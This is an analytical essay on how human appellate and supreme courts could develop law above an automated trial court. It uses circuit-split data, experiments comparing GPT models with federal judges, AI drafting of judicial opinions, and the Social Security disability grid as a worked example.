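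The United States has twelve regional federal courts of appeals, or circuits. None has to follow the others, and a disagreement between them on a point of law is called a circuit split. The Supreme Court's rules list such a conflict among the reasons for taking a case. Human judges could still sit on these appeals courts if the courts below were automated, but they would see only the cases that losing parties chose to appeal, all decided by the same software for much the same reasons.

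### A man standing next to a policeman

*Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012) began when a woman looked out of her window and told police that the man she had seen breaking into a car was the one standing next to an officer. Standing beside an officer can make anyone look guilty, but the police had not arranged for her to see him there. The question was whether a judge must check that such an identification is reliable before a jury hears about it. Four circuits required the check and others required it only when the police had created the suggestive situation, a disagreement that had lasted more than twenty years.

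The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the Constitution did not require the check. The majority worried about interfering with criminal trials. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the four circuits with the stricter rule had seen no flood of claims.

The split had shown the Supreme Court that the question was hard, and had given it reasoned opinions on both sides and some experience of how one rule worked. Of these, the experience was the weakest. Coenen and Davis (2021) note in *Percolation's Value* that Sotomayor cited only the four opinions adopting the rule and did not try to count the claims.

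*The Path of Law* (Taboni, 2025) traced 239 questions that were new to the federal appeal courts, in criminal law, search and seizure, and free speech, to measure how often the courts split. They split on 83, or 35 percent. The second court to rule disagreed with the first about one time in five. If six courts had agreed, the chance that the seventh would disagree was below 5 percent. Taboni found the questions by searching opinions for the phrase "first impression", so the figures cover only questions that a judge had recognised as new. Many splits last indefinitely because the Supreme Court often leaves them unresolved.

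Later courts agree more often partly because they read earlier courts' opinions. If each court ignored the others, the tenth would be as likely to disagree as the second. Former law clerks told Taboni that their judges used other circuits' opinions as guideposts before making up their own minds. This helps the judges but makes each extra ruling less informative. In what economists call an informational cascade, each court follows its predecessors, so a new ruling reveals nothing about what its own judges thought.

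### Whether to wait

While courts disagree, people in different regions live under different rules. Clark and Kastellec (2013) model the Supreme Court's choice of when to settle a disagreement as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone gathering information must decide when to stop and act. After each lower-court ruling, the Supreme Court can take up the question or wait for another court's judgment. It should wait as long as it expects the benefit of what it would learn from the next ruling to outweigh the harm from delay.

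Suppose each court independently has a 70 percent chance of choosing the better rule. A majority of three courts will then be right 78 percent of the time, a majority of five 84 percent, and a majority of seven 87 percent. If waiting for two more courts is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by at least 4 percentage points, the Supreme Court should step in after five, because going to seven adds less than that. But if all the courts run the same program, later rulings add no information, so the Supreme Court should step in after the first.

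Coenen and Davis doubt that percolation, or waiting while several lower courts consider a question, is usually worthwhile even with human courts. They describe a death penalty case in which Justice Marshall objected that prisoners might die while other courts considered the question. Justice Rehnquist wrote that people who had lost years earlier would take little comfort from learning that their cases were part of percolation. Businesses also have to spend money complying with rules that may not last.

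Coenen and Davis mainly argue that the Supreme Court can get most of the information that lower-court disagreement provides from other sources. Outside groups file briefs in 98 percent of its cases, about 800 a term. These briefs can supply arguments, describe other situations that a ruling would affect, and show which side has surprising supporters. Evidence from rival rules is hard to interpret because regions differ in many other ways, and judges who look only at a statute's wording may not care about it anyway. Coenen and Davis conclude that letting lower courts disagree first (percolation) is sometimes useful, particularly for questions of court procedure, which lower-court judges know at first hand, but they reject a general presumption in its favour.

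Coenen and Davis's argument is weaker for an automated court. The briefs arrive after the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case, and the two accept that lower-court rulings probably help it choose which cases to hear. A supreme court overseeing a million machine rulings a year would need more of that help. It would also lose what Coenen and Davis call signalling, as when a judge known for defending property rights rules against a property owner. Software with the same leanings everywhere could not produce such a surprising ruling.

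American patent law gives some idea of what happens without percolation, because one court, the Federal Circuit, hears nearly all patent appeals. Coenen and Davis report that some scholars think patent law has become rigid and captured by interest groups, and that one proposal would let other circuits hear patent cases too. Other scholars value the uniformity. The comparison with automated courts is imperfect because the Federal Circuit also specialises in patents, and its human judges can still dissent.

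### Sixty-one judges and GPT-5

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, with 61 US federal judges from an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann. The judges had to decide which state's law applied in the case of a woman severely injured in a car her friend was driving. A court had put her pain, scarring and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law would cap the award at $250,000.

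Klerman and Spamann varied three things, which produced eight versions of the case (a 2×2×2 design):

- **The court.** Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
- **The place.** Either the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
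- **Sympathy.** Either the injured woman or the driver came across as the more deserving person.

In 52 percent of cases, the judges gave the answer the experimenters considered correct. They did so in 10 of 13 cases under Wyoming's fixed rule and in 22 of 48 under South Dakota's looser standard. GPT-5 read the same documents 25 times for each version and gave the answer considered correct all 200 times. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the more sympathetic person.

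Posner and Saran caution against calling every departure a mistake. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, so judges who weighed them differently may have been using lawful discretion. Some may also have wanted the injured woman to receive full compensation. Only 31 percent of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although applying it was the expected answer in 46 percent of their cases. Two of the three who departed from Wyoming's rule avoided the cap by invoking a public policy exception. Posner and Saran suggest that such departures may help law develop and keep the public's acceptance. If so, a machine that always followed the rules would be a danger.

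Kansas's Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part in the experiment. The court relied on the right to a jury trial, which the judges had not anticipated. But they had been reluctant to apply a cap that was soon to be struck down, and GPT-5's rulings showed no such reluctance.

Much of the disagreement among the human judges, however, was confusion. Of the 26 judges who gave an unexpected answer in the South Dakota versions, 14 looked at where the two people lived after the accident instead of where they lived when it happened. The sample was also too small to show that judges disliked the cap. A supreme court would have had to read the opinions to tell mistakes from objections to the cap.

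*Judge AI*, the earlier study by Posner and Saran, used an appeal based on a real war-crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supported forces that attacked civilians, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that his support was specifically directed at the crimes. Some participants read a precedent that required this proof, and others read one that did not. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal.

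The defendant's character influenced the 31 federal judges, but the precedent had no clear effect on them. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o was influenced by the precedent and not clearly by the defendant's character, much like the law students who took the same test. When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40 percent of the time. *Judge AI* treats the resemblance to students as a sign that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals. That is debatable, because remorse after a war has little bearing on what the prosecution must prove.

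GPT-4o's written reasons were uniform too. It mentioned precedent in 99 percent of its short opinions and never discussed how the ruling would affect future behaviour. Judges discussed this in 16 percent of their opinions and students in 63 percent. If longer machine opinions followed the same pattern, a supreme court would often find the existing rule stated in them but little about whether it works well.

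### When twelve courts are worth 1.6

Statisticians can calculate how much several overlapping opinions are worth. Suppose $n$ courts each estimate the best answer with the same amount of random error, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. This is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging their estimates leaves $(1+(n-1)r)/n$ of one court's error variance, while averaging $m$ independent estimates leaves $1/m$. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

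$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.6$, twelve courts are equivalent to $12/7.6$, or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more courts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.7.

| Correlation between errors | 12 courts are worth | 100 courts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
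| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Human courts are not independent either. If rulings for each side are equally common, Taboni's finding that the second court disagrees one time in five implies a correlation of 0.6 between rulings. But courts also agree when one answer is clearly better. The same rate of disagreement would arise if the courts made independent errors and each chose the better answer 89 percent of the time. The formula requires the correlation between errors, which can't be calculated from agreement rates alone.

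The same caution applies to language models. Posner and Saran ran their case on seven other models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answers as GPT-5 throughout. The disagreement came from older or weaker models. GPT-4.1, for example, always chose the law of the state where both people had lived, regardless of which court was hearing the case, and so was right half the time. Two models may agree on a clear answer because both are competent. Still, if newer models increasingly follow the law exactly, courts that buy software from rival companies will disagree less over time.

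Models disagree more when a case leaves more room for argument. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 criminal cases written to be contestable. The most common charge in each case received an average of 64.5 percent of the predictions, and the predictions were unanimous in only three cases. Some of this variation came from differences in the instructions and evidence, because each model played 12 different jurors and decided with and without a statement from the defendant.

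Models from different companies could disagree usefully when existing law gives no clear answer. But if the law is clear and ought to change, they would probably all apply the old rule, and a supreme court could mistake their agreement for strong evidence that the rule was sound.

### Creating disagreement on purpose

A government could use different models in different regions and treat conflicts between them like circuit splits, but people's rights would then depend on which company had won the local contract. It would be fairer to have one model decide cases everywhere and run the others on the same files only for comparison. If the models disagreed in 2 percent of the hypothetical court's million cases, people would have 20,000 files to read, which would take about 3,300 hours at ten minutes each. Like other flags based on uncertainty, these disagreements would miss outdated rules that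 every model applies confidently.

A supreme court might learn more from regional differences if the government varied the rule and kept the model the same. Someone would have to think of the rival rule first, but software could then apply each rule consistently and record every result, so officials could count the claims that Sotomayor could only describe. They could also run both rules on old files to see which outcomes changed, without affecting anyone, though this would not show how people would behave under the new rule. Coenen and Davis warn that deliberately trying out rules on litigants can resemble research on people who never consented. This objection is serious when prison is at stake, but weaker when the rule only sets the length of a filing deadline.

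Courts can reserve a random share of cases for human trial judges without anyone having to identify the legal question in advance. Because the selection is random, a consistent gap between human and machine results can't be due to the kinds of case each receives. The judges should decide before they see the software's answer, or their rulings will drift towards it.

The next table assumes that a question arises in five cases a year and that a human judge spends two hours on each case.

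| Share of cases kept for people | Judges needed | Chance that a judge sees the question within ten years | Chance that it comes up at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 39% | 9% |
| 5% | 60 | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 120 | 99% | 97% |

Two human judges can disagree about a legal question only if each of them hears it, so a 1 percent share of cases would rarely produce anything like a circuit split. A 5 percent share looks much better, but a judge who hears a case won't necessarily question the rule. Most judges will follow settled law, as Bartlett did, and some departures will be mistakes like those in the choice-of-law experiment. Someone would have to compare the human opinions with the machine's and look for objections that recur.

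A human dissent is informative partly because judges don't write one in every case, which is why New York could use dissents in the 1890s to select questions for its highest court. Dissents would take far less work to write with software, but if it attached one to each of a million rulings, they would not show which cases deserved attention.

It may also be hard to get a model to disagree in earnest. *Judge AI* gave GPT-4o a well-known legal essay by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold the remorseful defendant's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But it upheld the conviction every time when told to apply each judge's philosophy itself. Even as a "realist", it used moral and practical arguments to defend the result that precedent required.

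The models that Coan and Surden tested were easier to sway, but when models disagree because their instructions differ, the disagreement mostly reflects who wrote the instructions. Coenen and Davis argue that partisan writers can supply useful ideas as well as neutral judges can, so machine dissents could still help a supreme court once it has chosen a question to decide.

Coenen and Davis also propose a kind of percolation that needs fewer lawsuits. The Supreme Court would take a case and invite lower-court judges to send in their views on the legal question, without waiting for each of them to receive a similar lawsuit. Nine human judges above an automated court could give their views in the same way on the 80 questions a year that flagging and sifting might produce. If each judge spent ten hours on each question, they would need 7,200 hours a year in total, roughly the working time of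 four people.

The nine judges should answer before reading one another's views, unlike the circuits that Taboni studied. If that kept the correlation between their errors to 0.2, their answers would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent opinions, more than twice as many as twelve courts with a correlation of 0.6 would provide. But the judges would not have heard from the parties directly, and they could answer only questions that somebody had already noticed.

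## What a human supreme court can do above an automated system

Supreme courts don't answer most of the questions people bring to them. The US Supreme Court receives about 4,000 petitions a year and decides about 60 cases with full opinions. The UK Supreme Court gives about 50 judgments a year. The Dutch Hoge Raad gave 276 civil rulings in 2025, but its 35 judges sit in small panels. All nine US justices sit on nearly every case, so appointing more would not let that court hear more cases.

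Flagging and sifting might produce 80 new legal questions a year from the hypothetical automated court. The US Supreme Court could hear only about 60 of them, even if it took no other cases. A court that sits in panels could hear all 80, though its panels might contradict each other.

The workload would be larger than this, because lower-court judges now do much of the work that follows a ruling. After *MacPherson*, judges in New York spent decades deciding which products and makers the new duty covered. If the lower courts were automated, the software would either settle these questions itself or return them to the human court as new questions. If half of all answers led to one further question, 80 original questions a year would become 80 + 40 + 20 and so on, for a total of 160.

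Each ruling would also reach more people at once, because software could apply it to every pending claim the next day. Among human trial judges, some read a new rule narrowly, some miss it for a while, and some distinguish it when it produces a bad result. If 2,000 claims a year depend on the rule and one phrase in it is badly chosen, the software would apply that phrase the same way to 6,000 claims in three years.

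The supreme court has a reason to rule narrowly, since no trial judge will soften its mistakes. But narrow rulings settle fewer questions, and the court can issue only a few dozen. It would probably have to leave most new questions to a human appeal court and take the ones on which the appeal judges disagree.

### The lawyers who watch the courts

US federal judges are surrounded by a community of people with strong incentives to follow the law, and Michaels expects that community to shrink if software replaces the judges. This could weaken the courts. Judges have no army, and Michaels suggests that their power to check Congress and the president may come largely from how widely this community spreads knowledge of the law.

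If people still sit on the appeal courts, the loss should be smaller than the one Michaels describes. But few lawyers argue in a supreme court. Most earn their living from disputes that end at trial or earlier, and they read new decisions because they may have to persuade a trial judge. If clients can use the software to find out how it would decide their case, lawyers have less reason to read new decisions. The supreme court would then have fewer people to write its briefs, criticise its rulings and look for the next test case.

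AI could also enlarge the audience for a new ruling, since a language model can explain it to anyone in a few minutes. But those readers would mostly want to know how the ruling affects them, such as whether a claim will succeed, and would have little reason to ask whether the rule is a good one. Legal scholars do ask that, and so far they seem to be doing their own writing. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used* (2026) quotes a count by Julian Nyarko, who ran articles from top law reviews through an AI-text detector. The detector found AI text in 25 of 165 articles from 2026, compared with 9 of 273 from 2025, but only about 1 percent of the words in the 2026 articles were AI-written.

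### Where appeal judges would learn the job

In countries with career judges, such as France and Germany, new judges usually start in the trial courts and move up. Automating those courts would remove the posts in which they learn. The United States and England appoint experienced lawyers instead, and many do well without having been trial judges. Of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court in 2025, only Sotomayor and Jackson had served as trial judges. Still, all nine learned law in a country where people tried the cases. A judge who has never watched a rule being applied to people in court knows it only from what other judges wrote.

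Reserving a random share of cases for human trial judges would also train future appeal judges. At a 2 percent appeal rate, the hypothetical system needs about 60 appeal judges. If each serves 15 years, four positions open each year. Reserving 5 percent of cases would employ about 60 trial judges. If they stay ten years on average, six leave each year, slightly more than the number needed to fill the vacancies. Reserving 1 percent would employ only 12, of whom about one would leave each year, too few to fill them.

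Sitting judges can lose skills too. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that judges in a recent survey worried about "skill atrophy".

### What a machine hearing would leave for the appeal

Appeal judges usually accept the trial judge's findings of fact because that judge saw the witnesses. That reason does not apply if software decided the case from documents, because the appeal judges can read the same documents. They may have to reconsider the facts as well as the law, leaving less time for new questions.

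In some ways the machine's record would be better than a human judge's. It could include every filing, every question the software generated, its instructions and the exact version of the model. An appeal court could rerun the case with one fact changed and see whether the result changed, which no one can do with a human judge. This works only if the operator keeps the old model working after its maker withdraws it, so the law would have to require an archived copy.

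As with a referred question, the record might leave out facts that existing law treats as irrelevant. At MacPherson's second trial, the jury heard evidence that Buick had not made a reasonable inspection of the wheel, which would have revealed the defect. A program applying the law of 1915 could have stopped once it was established that MacPherson bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court would then have had to decide whether carmakers owe a duty of care without knowing what care Buick had taken.

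When a case has been flagged or appealed, the software could ask both sides which facts would matter if the rule were different. Asking in every case would lengthen a million claims, most of them needlessly. If the two sides' answers conflict, a human judge should hear the witnesses before the legal question goes to the supreme court.

### Whether the court would stay human

A law that reserves the supreme court for human judges doesn't settle who drafts their opinions. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, points out that law clerks already ghostwrite the vast majority of US opinions, which the judge then adopts, and compares a judge's chambers to a painter's studio where the master signs the apprentices' work. A language model could easily do the same drafting.

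Some appeal judges have openly used AI tools. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the paragraph in a judgment. He already knew the answer and was about to write much the same thing. *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* (Browning, 2025) describes how Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeal judge, consulted AI tools for opinions in an insurance case and a sentencing case and called the exercise a "mini-experiment".

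It is hard to say how many other judges draft with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges, and 112 replied. According to LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), 61.6 percent had used AI in their work, but only two judges (1.8 percent) drafted orders, opinions or other filed documents with it. The survey provides almost no evidence about appeal courts, because the sample included 51 appeal judges and Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that only six of them answered. Judges who draft with AI may also have been less willing to reply.

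*The Bench-to-Bar AI Convergence* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that an analysis of more than 2,000 recent federal appellate decisions found signs of AI authorship. If so, the practice may have spread well beyond a few enthusiasts. But the article, from a training company's blog, gives too little detail to rely on, since it doesn't name the researchers, explain their method or say how many of the decisions showed such signs.

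Even a careful count of this kind would measure only wording. It could not distinguish a clerk who had a model tidy a paragraph from a judge who asked it which side should win, and it would miss a judge who took the model's answer and wrote the opinion by hand. The two judges' uses are the worrying ones for legal development. In Minnesota Lawyer (2026), a Florida judge describes asking AI to analyse the law in the parties' filings and being told whether it is "supported good law". That check is useful in a trial court but less so in a supreme court, which also has to decide whether the law should change.

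Human review of AI drafts has already failed in trial courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate missed invented citations in opinions that an intern and a law clerk had used AI on. The judges withdrew the opinions. Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court set aside an injunction by Wingate and gave the case to another judge. People caught these mistakes because anyone can look up whether a case exists. That check wouldn't catch a draft that cites real cases accurately but omits the best reason for changing the rule.

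A machine's wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced experts. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggested rating was right, the radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 45 percent. Supreme court judges have more time than radiologists, as well as colleagues and opposing lawyers to challenge them. But the result is a bad sign for a system in which fewer appeal judges have ever decided cases unaided.

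The danger is greater if both levels use the same model. Crootof notes that courts could combine the two common designs, so that AI makes the first ruling and a judge with an AI assistant hears the appeal. An assistant built on the same model would tend to support the first ruling.

Re expects some courts to forbid AI drafting in order to protect their own authority. Once readers know that software can write a persuasive opinion for either side, a well-argued opinion no longer shows much about who was right. Readers may then look at who decided, and judges can keep their authority by showing that they did the work themselves, just as people still admire chess grandmasters even though computers can beat them. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law written by a machine can have the same authority as human law even if its reasoning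 is equally good. A perfect AI draft is still a problem if authority depends on people having deliberated, but not if people only want good rules.

A complete ban would be hard to enforce, because nobody outside a judge's chambers sees how the drafting is done. A more workable rule would have each judge vote and write down the main reasons before anyone in chambers consults a model. The judges could then use AI to attack their reasoning and look for precedents they had missed. This would protect the decision, which matters most for legal development. A judge could still cheat, but would have to do so alone and on purpose. Following the rule would take each judge perhaps an hour per case.

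### Putting the ruling into the software

When the supreme court changes the law, a person has to say exactly what changed, alter the software, test it and decide which cases the change affects. A hypothetical ruling shows how this can go wrong.

A tenant has 30 days to contest a deduction from her deposit, counted from the day the landlord gives notice. Her landlord closes her account on its website when she moves out, then posts the notice only to that account. She learns of the notice three months later, and the automated court rejects her claim as late. The supreme court rules for her, holding that when a landlord gives notice only through an account it has already closed, the 30 days start when the tenant learns of the notice. The judges explain that people should not lose a right because of a notice they could not see.

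The programmers write, "If the landlord gave notice online, count 30 days from the day the tenant read it." This rule seems to match the judges' explanation and is convenient because the claim form already records how the landlord gave notice, though it has never recorded whether the account was open. The next table compares the two rules in cases where the tenant files within 30 days of learning of the deduction but more than 30 days after the notice.

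| Situation | Under the ruling | Under the programmers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord closed the account, then posted the notice only there | In time | In time |
| The account was open, but the tenant didn't log in for months | Late | In time |
| The account was closed, but the landlord also handed the tenant a letter | Late | In time |
| The tenant had closed the account herself | Not decided | In time |
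| The landlord sent a letter to the home the tenant had just left | Not decided | Late |

If tenants file 3,000 late claims a year after online notices, and the landlord had closed the account in 120 of them, the programmers' rule could revive the other 2,880, which the supreme court left barred. A language model that reads the judgment itself could make the same mistake, because the judges' explanation is broader than their holding. Human trial judges also read judgments too broadly, but they would not all make the same mistake at the same time.

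Running the old and new versions of the software on last year's late claims would expose the mistake. If almost all 3,000 results change, someone should ask whether the judges meant that. The form didn't record whether the account was closed, so someone has to read files to estimate how many results should have changed. Reading a random sample of 200 would take a little over 30 hours and turn up about eight closed accounts. If the change involved retraining a model, the testers should also run several thousand unrelated claims, because retraining can alter results that have nothing to do with deposits.

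The judges did not decide the last two situations in the table, so the software should send them to a person instead of picking an answer. Human judges can leave a point open until a case raises it, as Cardozo did with the wheel maker's liability, but software has to do something with such a case the day it arrives. Judges also sometimes have a good reason to leave a judgment vague. Five judges may be able to agree on a ruling for this tenant only if the opinion doesn't mention open accounts, and a programmer who fills that gap decides a point on which they could not agree.

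The operator should not do this work alone, particularly if it is an agency that dislikes the ruling. The supreme court's staff could write the test cases, with comments from lawyers on both sides, and publish them with the judgment. In the United States, federal judges may not rule on hypothetical cases, so the staff could only mark each test case as covered by the opinion or undecided. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the strongest AI models. A similar environment for the automated court's own software would let the supreme court's staff check the change without relying on the operator's word.

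The automated court can hold the affected claims while the new rule is being tested. A two-week delay would hold up about 115 late claims, which is far better than deciding them wrongly. After testing, the rule should apply to every pending case, as new rulings by human courts usually do.

Cases that have already been decided are harder to correct. If landlords had sent notices to closed accounts for six years, about 720 tenants would have lost under the old rule. Courts seldom reopen final judgments, partly because people need to rely on them and partly because finding and rehearing old cases costs so much. Software removes much of that cost, because it could list all 18,000 late claims that followed an online notice in those years and write to the tenants to ask whether they could still open their accounts at the time.

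But if old cases are easy to reopen, each change in the law becomes more expensive for the side that loses. A landlord might owe six years of deposits, and a government that had applied a bad benefits rule might owe billions. Judges who know this may hesitate to change the rule. They could apply the new rule only to pending and future cases. That would still reward the tenant who brought the question, but the other 720 would get nothing.

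## The Social Security disability grid as a working example

The US disability benefits system comes fairly close to having human courts oversee software that decides a million claims a year, an arrangement no country yet has. Since 1978, officials have decided many claims by looking up the answer in printed tables, and agency hearings and federal courts review their decisions. Lawyers call the tables the grid and their entries grid rules. A programmer could easily turn the tables into software, and their history is long enough to show which parts of the law kept changing and which did not.

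### Five steps and a table

The Social Security Administration, a federal agency, pays one benefit to disabled people who have worked long enough to be insured and another to disabled people with little money. State agencies make the first decisions on its behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) sets out the test for adults:

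1. Is the person earning more than a set amount from work ($1,620 a month for most people in 2025)? If so, the claim fails.
2. Does the person have a severe impairment that will last at least a year or end in death? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does the impairment match an entry in the agency's list of medical conditions, or equal one in severity? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can the person still do a job they held in the past five years? If so, the claim fails.
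5. Could the person adjust to other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy? The claim succeeds only if the answer is no.

Before the fourth step, an official has to judge how much the person can still do. According to the First Circuit's decision in *Sherwin v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, the burden of proof moves to the agency at the fifth step, where it must show that suitable jobs exist.

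The Social Security disability grid combines findings on a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience. "Sedentary" work involves lifting no more than 10 pounds, "light" work up to 20 and "medium" work up to 50. If all four findings match a rule exactly, the rule determines whether the claimant is disabled.

Carmen Campbell's claim reached the US Supreme Court as *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). She had worked as a hotel maid until a bad back and high blood pressure stopped her, and applied for benefits in 1979. An administrative law judge, who hears appeals inside the agency, found that her back was not bad enough for the medical list, and that she could no longer work as a maid but could do light work. She was 52, had a limited education (now defined as reaching the seventh to eleventh grade) and had done only unskilled jobs. The table below shows the results for her profile,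 and for some variations on it, under the current grid, the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*.

| Claimant | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell as the judge found her | 202.10 | Not disabled |
| The same, but aged 55 | 202.01 | Disabled |
| Aged 55, with skills she could use in lighter jobs | 202.03 | Not disabled |
| Aged 52, but unable to read or write | 202.09 | Disabled |
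| Aged 52, but able to do only sedentary work | 201.09 | Disabled |
| Aged 47 and able to do only sedentary work | 201.18 | Not disabled |

She would have gotten a different result if she had been three years older, with the same back condition, schooling and work history. The grid's drafters assumed that people find it harder to move into new kinds of work as they age, and set the main age cutoffs at 50 and 55. Any table needs cutoffs, and people just below one will always be similar to people just above it.

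### Did the agency have to name a job?

Before 1978 the agency relied on vocational experts, who testified at hearings about which jobs a claimant could do. Critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The caseload was also large, with about 2.3 million claims in 1981, more than 250,000 of which needed a hearing. The agency introduced the grid to make results more uniform and hearings shorter.

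Campbell lost at the agency's Appeals Council and in a federal trial court, then won in the Second Circuit. That court accepted the findings about her health, age, education and work. But it required the agency to name specific jobs she could do and describe what each involved, because otherwise she had no real chance to show that she couldn't do them. The agency recognised some 1,600 kinds of unskilled light and sedentary work, and the judges thought it could easily name a few. Seven other circuits had upheld the grid, so the Supreme Court took the case to settle the disagreement.

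The Supreme Court reversed the decision. In his opinion, Justice Powell separated two inquiries. How much Campbell could lift was a fact about her, and she was entitled to a hearing on it. The types and numbers of jobs in the national economy were the same for every claimant, so the agency could settle them once, in a public rulemaking, without proving them again at each hearing. Powell relied on claimants' continued ability to offer evidence that the grid did not fit them.

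All nine justices accepted the grid, but two were troubled by the hearing. One doctor had written, without explanation, that Campbell could return to "light-duty work". The administrative law judge rejected another doctor's report that she could lift no more than 10 pounds. She had no lawyer, and nobody told her what "light work" meant. She said several times that she couldn't lift things, but the judge never asked how much she could lift or, as Justice Brennan pointed out, how she did her shopping. If the judge had found a 10-pound limit, the sedentary table would have applied, and she would have counted as disabled under rule 201.09.

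Justice Marshall would have sent the case back. He read the Second Circuit's demand that the agency name specific jobs as a practical way to let Campbell explain what she couldn't do. Brennan replied that the judge already had a duty to ask her about her limitations, and that naming jobs was a poor substitute. Campbell later applied again, and the agency found her disabled from January 1981. The medical evidence was much the same, but this time the judge noticed emotional problems that made her back condition worse.

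The Supreme Court case was about jobs, but Campbell's first claim probably failed because nobody asked her the relevant questions. An automated court could easily do better, since software can ask every claimant about activities such as shopping. Copying the ruling on general facts would be more dangerous, because once an agency has settled such a fact by rule, no claimant can reopen it at a hearing, however old the finding is.

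### Ways off the grid

The grid determines the outcome of a claim only if it describes the person accurately. The only limits it covers are limits on strength, so it doesn't determine the outcome for someone whose only limits are of another kind, such as depression, poor eyesight or an inability to tolerate dust. If someone has both kinds of limit, the official first checks whether the strength limits alone lead to a finding of disabled. If not, the official uses the grid as a guide and considers how many jobs the other limits rule out.

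People who fall between two levels of strength also get an individual decision, as do those who can't do the full range of sedentary work, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Effects of a Less Than Sedentary Residual Functional Capacity* (2026). Officials must not apply the age lines "mechanically" in borderline cases, so they may treat a claimant a few weeks short of 55 as if they were already 55.

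When the grid does not direct the result, an official can generally refuse a claim by naming three occupations the person could still do, with evidence from a vocational specialist. These claimants get roughly what the Second Circuit wanted for Campbell. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials use the grid as a guide more often than they let it direct the result. Even this simple table therefore leaves most of the decisions it is used in to a person's judgement.

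Courts of appeals developed much of disability law around these exceptions to the grid. Pain can limit people in ways that a strength test misses, and the Fourth Circuit developed its own law on how officials should assess it. *Disability Programs* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists the assessment of pain among the main disputes. The Second Circuit held in 1986 that the opinion of a claimant's own doctor binds the agency unless substantial evidence contradicts it. The agency wrote its own version of that rule in 1991, and the Second Circuit upheld it. The agency later stopped giving these opinions special weight for claims filed from late March 2017. The Eleventh Circuit came closest to changing the grid itself. It accepted the tables in general but found their use of age arbitrary, an issue the Supreme Court left open in Campbell's case.

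Most of these rulings changed how officials find the facts, but not the rules that turn those facts into a result. Changes to those rules came mainly from the agency. In 2024 it shortened how far back it looks at past jobs from 15 years to five. It has also stopped counting an inability to communicate in English as an educational disadvantage, which could have mattered to Campbell, who was born in Panama and had trouble speaking and writing English. I would expect appeals in an automated court with similar exits to also change mainly how facts are found.

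 Appeal judges would rule on how the software finds facts, and would seldom get to reconsider a result that follows automatically from them.

### Children without an exit

The law gave benefits to a child from a poor family whose impairment was of "comparable severity" to one that would disable an adult. But the agency once stopped at the third step when it evaluated children. It paid those whose condition matched or equalled an entry in the medical lists and refused all the others, while adults who missed the lists went on to an individual assessment.

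Lawyers filed a class action in July 1983 over the agency's rules for children. A trial court upheld the rules in 1986, the Third Circuit rejected them in 1988, and the US Supreme Court struck them down 7–2 in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990). The agency had argued that the fourth and fifth steps made no sense for children because children don't have work histories. The Court answered that officials could look at how an impairment affects a child's normal daily activities, and that this was no vaguer than asking whether an adult could do any job in the economy. The order covered the whole country, according to the Social Security Administration's instructions to its judges.

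The grid is as rigid as the children's rules were, but courts upheld it largely because people it describes badly can get an individual decision. *Zebley* does not give everyone a right to one, because the case rested on the statute's phrase "comparable severity", which Congress replaced with a stricter definition in 1996. If legislators want an automated court to keep individual decisions for people the rules describe badly, they should write that right into the statute in terms judges can enforce.

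### Nut sorters and reptile farmers

The agency's main source on which jobs exist is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Labor Department catalogue of more than 12,000 occupations. The department developed it in 1938 and last updated it in 1991, but most of the entries date from 1977. The grid's count of 1,600 unskilled light and sedentary occupations is older and comes from a supplement published in 1966. That count was 17 years old when the Supreme Court ruled against Campbell on the ground that a rulemaking had tested such facts, and it is now 60 years old.

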